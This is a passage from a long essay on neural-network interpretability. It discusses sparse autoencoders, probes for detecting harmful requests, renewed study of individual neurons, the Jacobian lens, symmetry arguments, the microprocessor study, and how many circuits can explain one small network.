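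Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 entries. The second autoencoder had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The entry for Albert Einstein was split into pieces that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. To check that the pieces were meaningful, the team gave a language model descriptions of them and asked which of five entries they came from. The model chose correctly 73 per cent of the time on a sample of 1,000, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

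However, the smaller parts accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, so "Einstein" may contain something specific to Einstein that they leave out. The experiment shows that the entries of a large dictionary often have internal structure and that the dictionary's size affects where the divisions fall, but it does not show that the parts are more basic than the whole.

A defender of an ideal set could answer that a small dictionary is a coarser map of the same territory. Bricken and colleagues had said something like this, and had noticed that entries sometimes merge as well as split when the dictionary grows. The answer works for the base64 entries, where the finer distinctions were real properties of the text. It works less well for blue squares, because the penalty created some of the larger dictionary's divisions. Leask and colleagues were unsure whether canonical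 units exist. They recommended trying several dictionary sizes and using the one that suits the task, and thought autoencoders "may still be useful tools".

### Google DeepMind's practical test

Researchers could measure whether sparse autoencoders were useful without first agreeing on what the true features were. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had put a great deal of work into sparse autoencoders, reported an attempt to do this. They reasoned that if the tool was a real advance, it should already help with some task that people cared about for other reasons.

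The team chose the task of detecting when a user wants help with something harmful, including in kinds of request absent from the training examples. The usual method is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of a model's activations and compares it with a threshold. Researchers train the weights on labelled examples. Such a probe can use every activation, so it might pick up accidental patterns in the examples. The team expected a probe limited to a few meaningful dictionary entries to make fewer mistakes on new material.

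They trained the probes on 4,046 examples from Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, and tested them on 3,850 examples of a different kind. The ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect on both. A probe that used one dictionary entry could not fit the training examples. A probe that used about 20 entries fit them and did well on new examples of the same kind, but it was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

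The team then trained an ordinary probe on the autoencoder's copy of the activations. This probe also did worse on unfamiliar requests than one trained on the original activations, which suggests the copy had lost information relevant to the task.

The autoencoder did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless examples came from sources with different formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. A probe could use these differences to separate the examples without detecting harmfulness. The team corrected the data before making the comparison. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could detect such flaws about as well. They also compared autoencoders with ordinary probes under deliberately difficult conditions. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same research, reports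 no consistent advantage for the autoencoders.

These results are bad for the autoencoder as a practical tool, but they are harder to interpret as evidence about units. A linear probe learns from labelled examples of what the researcher wants to find, whereas an autoencoder has to divide up all the activations without labels. Smith and colleagues also pointed out that the model might not represent harmful intent as a single concept. The probe would then be combining many different clues, and the autoencoder would correctly have no entry for harmful intent. Alternatively, the model might have the concept and the autoencoder might have missed it. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

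Smith and colleagues made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in them. They still expected autoencoders to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour and finding faults in data, and thought some of the method's problems might be fixable. They were less hopeful about recovering a true set of concepts, and said it was unclear whether such a set existed.

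## 2026: the return to individual neurons

When sparse autoencoders proved less useful than researchers had hoped, some went back to studying individual neurons, which the autoencoders were meant to replace as the unit of analysis. Four studies from 2026 report that these neurons are much easier to understand than most of the field had believed. The change comes partly from better measurement and partly from a new definition of a neuron's role, based more on what the neuron contributes to the model's output and less on the inputs that make it fire.

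### Two hundred neurons for one verb

In January, Arora and colleagues at Stanford University and the research organisation Transluce began with subject-verb agreement. A language model that has read "The secretaries near the cars" should continue with "have" rather than "has". The team looked for the smallest set of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, that is enough to make this choice. Researchers call such a set and its internal connections a circuit.

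To test a circuit, the team held everything outside it at its average activation and let the circuit run normally. They measured m, the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the incorrect one, and computed

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

where m_full comes from the whole model and m_none from a model with every unit at its average. If m is 5 for the whole model, 1 with everything averaged and 4.8 for the circuit, faithfulness is 3.8 / 4, or 0.95. They also averaged only the circuit and left the rest alone, which should destroy the model's preference for the right verb.

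Earlier comparisons had found that circuits built from autoencoder entries were much smaller than circuits built from neurons. Arora and colleagues found two problems with those comparisons. The first was that researchers had used the list of numbers that a layer adds to the residual stream instead of the neurons' activations. Each number in that list blends the outputs of all 14,336 neurons in the layer. Switching to activations made the neuron circuits about a hundred times smaller.

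The second problem was that the method for ranking units by importance is noisy in deep networks. The team replaced it with RelP, which treats each nonlinearity as a straight line while calculating the scores, but they still tested the resulting circuits on the original model. With both changes, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness, and the autoencoder no longer had an advantage.

Better measurement changed the answer here because the task and the standard of success stayed the same. But a small circuit shows that few neurons matter for a task, not that a person can say what each one means. A tie with the autoencoder isn't evidence that its features are unreal, but it does remove one reason for training an autoencoder, which always copies the activations with some error.

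The team then studied meaning by asking a related model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons, and they sorted 23 with especially meaningful descriptions into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. Turning a group up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, adjusting one neuron in layer 23 switched most of the answers from the capital to the state.

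Some neurons therefore have clear jobs, but this experiment can't show how many do. The researchers chose the 23 because their descriptions made sense, after excluding 12 others by hand. They also acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### The cat and car neuron again

Cammarata helped write the 2020 essay that introduced the neuron for cats and cars. In October 2026 he argued that he and his colleagues had misread the neuron. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that he now thinks it responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. If he is right, a V shape with no cat or car should also activate the neuron, which is easy to check.

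His objection to their other famous example is more fundamental. The 2020 essay's example of superposition was InceptionV1, a vision network that spread information about cars over several dog neurons. The team had assumed that later neurons would recover this information by combining the dog neurons' outputs. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron does this. If he is right, the network wasn't storing information about cars there. He also knows of no other published circuit of this kind, so the field had relied heavily on a single example.

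Cammarata then retrained InceptionV1 with newer design changes that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer had been interpretable, but 99 to 100 per cent were easily interpretable in the improved version. If a shortage of neurons had forced the original to mix unrelated things, the new network should have mixed them too, since it was the same size.

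He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular cars. The toy models of superposition suggest that a small network would instead pack unrelated rare features together. His results are good evidence that faulty design caused most of the mess in InceptionV1. However, "easily interpretable" is a judgement, and naming objects in photographs may be an unusually tidy task.

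His evidence on language models is weaker. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, by contrast, the human rater for Bricken and colleagues could form no hypothesis about the median neuron in their small model, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable.

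The jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent reflects changes in the models and the way of counting as well as better tools. Cammarata warns that the figure depends on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single thing. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. One tool reported unrelated functions for the same neuron because it used only the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that the next word was "boat".

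He thinks most of the remaining mixtures come from a process he calls recursive generalization. During training, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might call "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated.

A patient researcher can find a chain of associations between almost any two things. Watching the neuron during training partly guards against this, because the intermediate steps should appear in the right order. If a neuron acquired two functions with no step between them, that would count against the idea.

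Cammarata calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis. Chris Potts of Stanford said that it amounts to little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. That criticism seems fair for the 90 per cent figure, but less fair for the retrained vision networks, which anyone can browse.

### Positive and negative activations

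Cammarata counts poles because of the way recent language models calculate a neuron's activation. With a ReLU, a neuron can only add its fixed list of numbers to the stream or add nothing. Many newer models instead combine two weighted sums, a gate g and a second sum u:

activation = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

When g is large and positive, SiLU(g) is close to g, and the gate is open. When g is negative, SiLU(g) is a small negative number that never falls below about −0.28. This gives four cases.

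| Gate g | Second sum u | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.3 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.3 |

In the first two rows the neuron has strong but opposite effects. If w is its fixed list, it adds 5.7 × w in one case and subtracts the same amount in the other. A researcher who examines only the positive activations will miss half of what the neuron does. One who groups both signs together may find two unrelated sets of inputs and call the neuron polysemantic, although their opposite signs make them easy to distinguish in the rest of the network.

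*GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) recommends going further and separating all four cases, because their functions are sometimes quite different. The last two rows may matter even though they look negligible. When Goodfire's researchers removed weak activations from a model, they used the double-negative ones, as in the last row, to restore its reasoning.

Separating a neuron's positive and negative responses is partly a better measurement and partly a more generous definition. Under the older definition, a neuron that responded positively to one thing and negatively to something unrelated was one polysemantic neuron, whereas Cammarata counts it as two clean poles. The change makes sense if one wants to know what the rest of the network receives, but "90 per cent of poles" does not mean "90 per cent of neurons".

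### Keeping only the strongest activations

In November Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, published more systematic tests on another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer divides its neurons into groups called experts, and a component called a router chooses a few experts for each token. One shared expert runs for every token.

They first removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in the chosen experts. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9 per cent. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme activations, roughly the top 3 per cent and the bottom 3 per cent.

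They then asked what each neuron was doing when it fired strongly. For each case, they traced which earlier neurons had driven it and which later parts of the model used its output, then grouped similar traces into what they call modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The team used random directions as a baseline, a sensible precaution after autoencoders had produced readable entries from untrained networks. A random direction mixes many neurons, so if it had as few modes as a single neuron, neurons would not be special. They describe neurons as atomic units of computation.

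Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. Using only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because a passage about Colorado, for example, differs from random text in many ways. It would be harder to distinguish it from a passage about Utah.

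Two other tests were more demanding. When the team switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, they repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. They also used descriptions to write new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens, which would probably not have been possible if the descriptions only summarized old examples.

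The removal test and the predictions are new measurements, but the modes involve a new definition. Tigges and colleagues classify a neuron mainly by its role in the network and treat the similarity of the texts that activate it as secondary. They argue that responses that look unrelated may have something in common that we can see once we know what computation they support.

The sparsity result came from a single model, so inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23 open models. For each model, the group measured how many neurons had to stay active on a token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, which supports Tigges and colleagues. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent as the models grew. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still increased.

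| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These models are all dense, so they have no router and run every neuron on every token. Even in the model that Tigges and colleagues used, the result depends on whether one counts the shared expert. They kept about 7.8 per cent of the neurons in the chosen experts but left the shared expert untouched. When inneratom-ai included it, the same procedure kept about 18 per cent.

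A router can also make neurons look cleaner by sending similar tokens to the same expert, whose neurons then seem selective partly because they process a narrow range of text. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that sorting the tokens with an ordinary clustering method made neurons look almost as selective as the router did. The group hasn't checked this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

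None of these counts directly contradicts the claim that individual neurons are readable, because a person could understand each of 286,000 neurons and still be unable to follow what they do together. But "already clean" suggests something simpler than that.

### What a neuron adds

One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", but someone who only lists the inputs that activate it will probably call it polysemantic. An earlier automated description of its inputs doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, use this neuron to argue that researchers should look at what a neuron contributes as well as what makes it fire.

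An earlier paper with a similar idea, *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025), compared what neurons detect with what they write in 12 language models. Many neurons detect a direction in the residual stream and then strengthen or remove it. Strengthening was more common in the early and middle layers, and removal became more common in later layers.

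A neuron's output is a long list of numbers, so Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to translate it into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues had introduced the lens in July in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) to find the concepts a model is ready to put into words.

At the end of a language model, the program multiplies the final stream by a table, W_U, to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. An older method called the logit lens applies the same table to the stream in an earlier layer. This often fails because the later layers have not yet put the information in the form that W_U requires.

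The J-lens estimates that transformation. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change, in this case how much each number in the final stream would change after a tiny change to each number in the earlier stream. These rates depend on the text, so the lens takes their average over many prompts and positions:

J = average of (∂h_final / ∂h_layer)

readout = W_U × J × w

Here h is the stream and w is the neuron's fixed list. The neuron tends to promote the tokens with the highest readouts. If adding a little of w raises the score for "John" at a rate of 3 on one prompt and 5 on another, the average is 4. For negative activations, researchers must read −w instead, as with the John neuron, whose gate is open only when its activation is negative.

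Averaging can also hide a neuron's effects. If a neuron raises a token's score at a rate of 4 in half of all contexts and lowers it at the same rate in the other half, its readout for that token is zero. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) shows mathematically that the J-lens approximates the best possible linear readout, with errors where the model's behaviour is strongly nonlinear. Barez and colleagues point out that the lens also works one token at a time, although many concepts take several tokens to express. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens was most informative between about 38 and 92 per cent of the way through the model. Before that its readouts were noisy, and after that they mostly repeated the output.

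Researchers are still improving the lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions in the text contribute very noisy rates, which spoil the average. Their new version calculates a separate Jacobian for each cluster of similar activations and mostly discards the clusters with poor readouts. This carries some risk of keeping whatever looks meaningful, much as Higgins and Daneo-Moore kept the fractures that showed mesosomes. But in the team's tests, the new version was also more reliable at finding intermediate steps that the model used in its reasoning.

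Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model, which answers an older worry that each layer might use its own code.

The low figure is partly a result of the new definition. Whatever makes a neuron fire, it can only add or subtract its fixed list, so the John neuron could respond to a hundred unrelated kinds of text and still contribute one concept. The figure is still a real finding, since training could have produced lists that promoted several unrelated words at once. But it doesn't contradict the observation from 2020 that many neurons fire for apparently unrelated things.

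Whether to prefer the new definition depends partly on what one wants to do. In a second article, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons as practical tools, choosing them by both their inputs and their outputs, with no extra training. These neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. They also detected harmful text better than a keyword search did. Like the autoencoders in Google DeepMind's test, they usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they take much less work to try.

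### What superposition still explains

A defender of superposition could accept nearly everything about the John neuron. The model must distinguish a password cracker from an apostle, and one neuron that adds "John" can't do that without other neurons. The model would then represent each man or program with a combination of neurons, and the John neuron would be part of several combinations. This is close to the view of Turner and colleagues that each neuron contributes to several features.

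Shone and Dunlap's results on facts are similar. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. These neurons mostly represented related concepts, so a person can still interpret them, but no single neuron holds the fact. Some researchers who accept the case for neurons have started looking for groups of them. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) takes its motivation from Cammarata and searches for communities of neurons that produce a behaviour together.

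There is also a theoretical argument for superposition. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) assumes that the world consists of distinct causes, each usually absent, and derives the best neural code for them. The best code gives each cause its own neuron if there are enough neurons and their activations can't be negative. With too few neurons, it spreads the causes over many of them in a way that a suitable method can undo. This second result would explain why sparse autoencoders find anything meaningful. But nobody knows how many causes a language model tracks, so we can't tell from the theorems which case applies to it. Many recent models also allow negative activations, so they don't meet the condition for the first result.

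Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects compression in the residual stream but not among the MLP neurons. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B is a list of 4,096 numbers, and about 459,000 neurons write to it, each using its own fixed list of numbers. These lists can't all be at right angles to one another, so some overlap is unavoidable. Linsefors doesn't expect the same among the neurons because overlap everywhere would create too much interference, and the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. Linsefors also notes that a Goodfire method for splitting a model's weights into working parts found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons. If the neurons were storing extra features by superposition, there should be more parts than neurons.

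This would let both sides keep much of their evidence. Researchers who train autoencoders on the stream would be right to look for overlapping directions, and those who study the MLP to start with neurons. Linsefors adds that superposition isn't a very useful concept in practice, though its defenders would presumably disagree.

Other evidence suggests that the neurons in ordinary networks are far from clean. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a small language model designed so that only a few neurons are active at a time. A second model described each neuron from the text that activated it most, then used the description to predict which new examples would activate it. Its predictions were right 86.6 per cent of the time for the sparse network, 43 per cent better than for an ordinary network with the same loss. The score for the ordinary network must therefore have been about 61 per cent,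 and guessing would give 50. If ordinary neurons were already easy to read, designing a network for readability should have helped much less. Cammarata could reply that this test uses the older definition, since the descriptions were based only on inputs, and that stronger tools would have found better descriptions.

Readable neurons may also coexist with features that are harder to see. In an earlier attempt to make neurons more readable, researchers changed the nonlinearity, which raised the share of neurons that people could quickly explain from 35 to 60 per cent. There was evidence that the change also hid other features by making them faint, and that the network amplified them later. Similar features might be hidden in the weak activations that Tigges and colleagues removed. A small rise in average loss doesn't rule this out, because losing a feature that matters on only one token in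 100,000 would barely change the average.

### Which texts, and which models

All these studies describe neurons from samples of text, and different samples can produce different descriptions. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), which takes no side on whether neurons or features are the right units, explains which controls a more careful reading would need. To find neurons for the "for" loop, a common instruction in computer programs, researchers usually show the model examples of such loops and see which neurons respond. They should also show it the word "for" outside a loop, and measure how the same neurons behave on ordinary code. Without those controls, they can't tell whether a neuron detects the loop or just the word.

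Looking at contributions reduces this problem, since a neuron's fixed list doesn't depend on the text a researcher chose. It doesn't remove the problem, because the J-lens is an average over text, and researchers still need examples to learn when the neuron fires.

The choice of text matters especially for safety, where the aim is to anticipate behaviour nobody has seen yet. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Goodfire used and lists some that would make a harder test, including patterns a model has to learn from the prompt itself, nonsense, odd tokens that make models misbehave, and prompts designed to get round safety training. A description should also tell us more about what the model will do than we could learn from the prompt alone.

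According to the same post, it is unfortunate that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether the methods work on models with secret designs, though at least some of the methods will probably carry over. Cammarata reports similar results in open models with trillions of parameters, so size alone doesn't seem to be the obstacle. Anthropic's staff can run the J-lens on Claude, but other researchers can't repeat the work without its weights. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports his estimate that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models.

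## What complete access to a network can and cannot decide

The main difference between the two disputes is that Golgi and Cajal disagreed about a junction that no light microscope could resolve, whereas a researcher with a copy of a language model can read every weight and activation exactly. The dispute about network neurons has continued despite this access, so it is not about something too small to see.

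Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that imprecise instruments limit most sciences, but observations of a network are exact and anyone can repeat an experiment perfectly. They compare interpretability researchers to a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will. Physicists usually look for mathematics that describes what they observe, whereas interpretability researchers start with the mathematics and run experiments to find out what it does.

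### Access without an instrument

A reasonable reply is that researchers can have complete access to a network and still lack the instruments to study it. Anatomists could cut brain tissue long before they could harden it, slice it thinly and stain it, and a fresh cut showed them very little about nerve cells. A printout of eight billion weights may be like a fresh cut. On this view, sparse autoencoders and the J-lens are early attempts at a stain, and a good one may still come.

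Olah made a similar point in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), where he compared a network's weights to a compiled computer program, which contains machine instructions but not the programmer's names for things. Understanding such a program first requires working out how to divide the computer's memory into variables. Suppose four neighbouring bytes contain 67, 65, 84 and 83. In a standard code for text they spell "CATS", but as a single number they make 1,128,354,899. Reading the bytes more carefully cannot show which interpretation is right, but watching whether the program prints four letters or does arithmetic with one number can. Olah argued that researchers must likewise divide a network's activations into meaningful pieces.

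Exact weights can also mislead. The residual stream is narrow compared with the number of components that write to it and read from it, so a calculation from the weights may show a strong link between two features that are never active together. Turner and colleagues recall that Anthropic's researchers found many such links in Claude 3.5 Haiku that went unused across millions of tokens. These links exist in the weights, so they are not artefacts in the microscopist's sense, but a wiring diagram that included them would show connections the model does not use.

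The reply explains why complete access has not produced understanding, but it is a less convincing reason to expect a better instrument to end the dispute. The electron microscope gave anatomists information that no light micrograph contained, whereas an autoencoder or a J-lens calculates its results from numbers that researchers could already obtain. If two of these tools divide the same activations differently, reading the activations more precisely will not help, and researchers have to decide which calculation answers their question.

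### One calculation, two sets of axes

A small example shows how two descriptions can differ although the behaviour is identical. Take a network with two inputs, two units in the middle and one output, and leave out the nonlinearity:

h₁ = x₁ + 2x₂
h₂ = 3x₁ + x₂
y = 2h₁ + h₂

If both inputs are 1, the middle units have activations 3 and 4, and the output is 10. In matrix form, y = W₂W₁x, where W₁ has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), and W₂ is (2, 1).

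Suppose we now rotate the axes of the middle layer by about 53 degrees. The rotation matrix R has rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), and its inverse, R⁻¹, reverses the rotation. The product RW₁ gives new incoming weights with rows (3, 2) and (1, −1), and W₂R⁻¹ gives new outgoing weights (2, −1). With the same inputs, the middle units now have activations 5 and 0, and the output is still 10.

The two versions agree for every input, because R⁻¹ cancels R:

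W₂W₁ = (W₂R⁻¹)(RW₁)

Both simplify to y = 5x₁ + 5x₂. Any other invertible R would also work, so there are infinitely many versions. This input activates both units in one version but only a single unit in another. A researcher can look up which version the computer has stored, but the network behaves the same with any of them.

A nonlinearity changes this. The table shows the output of both versions before and after adding a ReLU to each middle unit.

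| Inputs | Original, no ReLU | Rotated, no ReLU | Original, ReLU | Rotated, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0, 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The rotated version is now a different network, because the ReLU removes negative numbers along each axis and the two versions have different axes. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) proves that the only freedom left is to reorder the neurons, or to multiply one neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. These changes are like relabelling the axes of a graph or switching from metres to centimetres. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes ways to compare two networks while ignoring exactly these differences.

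In the gated neurons of newer models, we can also flip the signs of both the second weighted sum and the neuron's fixed list without changing what the neuron adds to the stream. Which of Cammarata's two poles we call positive is therefore a convention, although the difference between them is real.

This is a good argument for starting with neurons in the MLP, where each one has its own nonlinearity. It also fits Linsefors's distinction between the MLP and the residual stream, since a standard language model does not apply a separate nonlinearity to each number in the stream. But it does not show that each neuron represents one thing. Olah expected nonlinearities to encourage features to line up with neurons, much as a processor that works on bytes encourages programmers to store one thing in each byte, but he still thought many neurons could not be understood that way. In the toy code for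 cats, chairs and bread, every neuron could have its own ReLU and still have no meaning on its own.

### A chip with nothing hidden

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested how much complete access helps by studying a chip that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502, used in early home computers such as the Commodore 64. Another team had dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon through a light microscope, and worked out how all 3,510 transistors were connected. Their map was accurate enough to simulate the chip running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording recorded every transistor while each game started up, then analysed the recordings as neuroscientists would analyse recordings from a brain.

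They began by removing transistors one at a time. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the others stopped only one game. A careless observer might mistake one of these for a "Donkey Kong transistor", but they perform simple operations, such as part of an addition, that one game happened to need as it loaded.

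Next they checked whether each transistor's activity depended on the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, as a neuroscientist might check whether a nerve cell responds to light. A few transistors showed a strong relationship, though none of them had anything directly to do with brightness. Another method looked for parts of the chip that influenced each other. It correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers temporarily, affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

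The most successful method summarised the activity of all the transistors as six patterns. Some of the patterns matched real signals, including the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. But none of the methods revealed that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and sends numbers to a unit that adds or compares them, which is what engineering students learn about such chips.

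The useful explanation describes registers and adders, each made of many transistors, and mostly ignores what any single transistor does, so a perfect list of parts did not supply the units of the explanation. Missing data did not cause the failure, and neither did doubt about the parts, because everyone agrees where one transistor ends and the next begins. The wiring maps of worms and flies have a similar limitation, but researchers also lack much of the information about how each cell in them behaves.

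But the study does not rule out that someone could work out how the chip works from the recordings. Jonas and Kording thought removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single calculation, because starting a video game uses many operations at once. They also thought a correct guess about the structure would be fairly easy to test, so the hard part is coming up with the guess.

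*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) applies this lesson to AI and argues that interpretability researchers are repeating the mistake by looking for correlations without a prior theory of which structures do what. This criticism is too harsh on the best recent work. Tigges and colleagues, for example, tested their neuron descriptions in ways that went well beyond finding correlations. The chip is also an easier case in one respect, because anyone can check an explanation of it against its designers' plan, and a trained network has no such plan.

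### Eighty-five circuits for one small network

Without a plan of the network, several explanations of it might be equally good. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such explanations in a network with only two hidden layers of three neurons each. They trained it to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Simpler logical steps can produce XOR in different ways. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse.

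The team first tested every possible circuit in the network, meaning every subset of its neurons and connections, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical step, and found an average of 536 complete interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

The number is so large partly because more than one interpretation can fit the same neuron. Suppose a neuron adds the two inputs, so that its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The same activations show the neuron detecting that at least one input is 1 if we count anything above 0.5 as "on", or that both are 1 if we count only values above 1.5.

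The team also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for neurons that could be carrying out their steps. This test was stricter because when the researchers changed the activations that stood for a step, the output had to change exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

The problem grew with the size of the network. As the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had only one explanation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

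Real models may be less ambiguous than these totals suggest. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so few cases could rule out a wrong explanation, and the networks had more neurons than they needed. When the team trained a network on several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four operations. A language model uses its neurons for many tasks, which could narrow the possibilities further, though its size has the opposite effect. A circuit that can perform the task alone is also not necessarily the one the intact network relies on.

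The result is still a problem for anyone who treats a working circuit as the explanation. The verb-agreement circuit that Arora and colleagues found works almost perfectly, but another set of neurons might too. Their second test, which disabled only the circuit, would rule out some of the alternatives. Preferring the simplest explanation did not settle the matter in the XOR experiments, and Méloux and colleagues doubted that one extra neuron would justify rejecting a completely different account. They suggested requiring an explanation to pass several kinds of test, much as microscopists looked for agreement between independent methods. They also said a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the ones we have let us predict and control the network.

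### Facts, units and functions

Arguments about network neurons often combine disagreements about facts, the choice of unit, and function. Complete access helps more with some of these than with others.

A disagreement is about facts when both sides accept the definitions. For example, Cammarata denies that any later neuron in InceptionV1 reassembles the scattered information about cars, and anyone with a copy of the network can check this by following the connections. The finding that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once is also a factual claim, once we accept how Shone and Dunlap define a contribution. Disputes like these should be short because settling them doesn't require better instruments.

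People can agree on every measurement and still disagree about which unit to use. Arora and colleagues found that neuron circuits and autoencoder circuits tied on size, so size is no longer a reason to prefer either. The counts by inneratom-ai are also compatible with opposite judgements. Someone who cares about the share of neurons in use may call a larger model cleaner, while someone who has to follow all the active neurons may call it less clean. The choice of unit is still not arbitrary, because some units predict the model's behaviour on new text better than others, or reappear more reliably when researchers repeat the training.

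A part's function is what it does for the rest of the network. The neuron that Arora and colleagues used to switch answers from capitals to states clearly affects the output, but switching the answers doesn't show whether the neuron carries the request for a capital, holds back the name of the state, or strengthens a signal from other neurons. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role.

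In zebra finches, briefly silencing one region of the brain disrupts the bird's song at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. The sudden silencing had disrupted other regions that could work without the silenced one. Language models can also partly compensate when researchers remove some of their attention components. Experiments can settle a question about function, but someone first has to work out what result to expect under each proposed function.

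Golgi and Cajal disagreed about a question of fact, whether nerve cells fuse. Both knew what fusion would mean, and a sharp enough picture could show it. The current dispute about neurons and features in AI networks is mostly about units and functions, so it is closer to Golgi's argument from the dentate gyrus, which the electron microscope did not settle.

The two questions are easy to confuse. *Fused-MemBrain* (2024), which describes a design for a brain-inspired computer chip, presents Golgi's theory as a claim that nerve cells are fused and that the fused net is the main structure that integrates signals. It then says that electron microscopy led to the theory's rejection, although the micrographs were evidence only against fusion.

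### Better concepts or better tools

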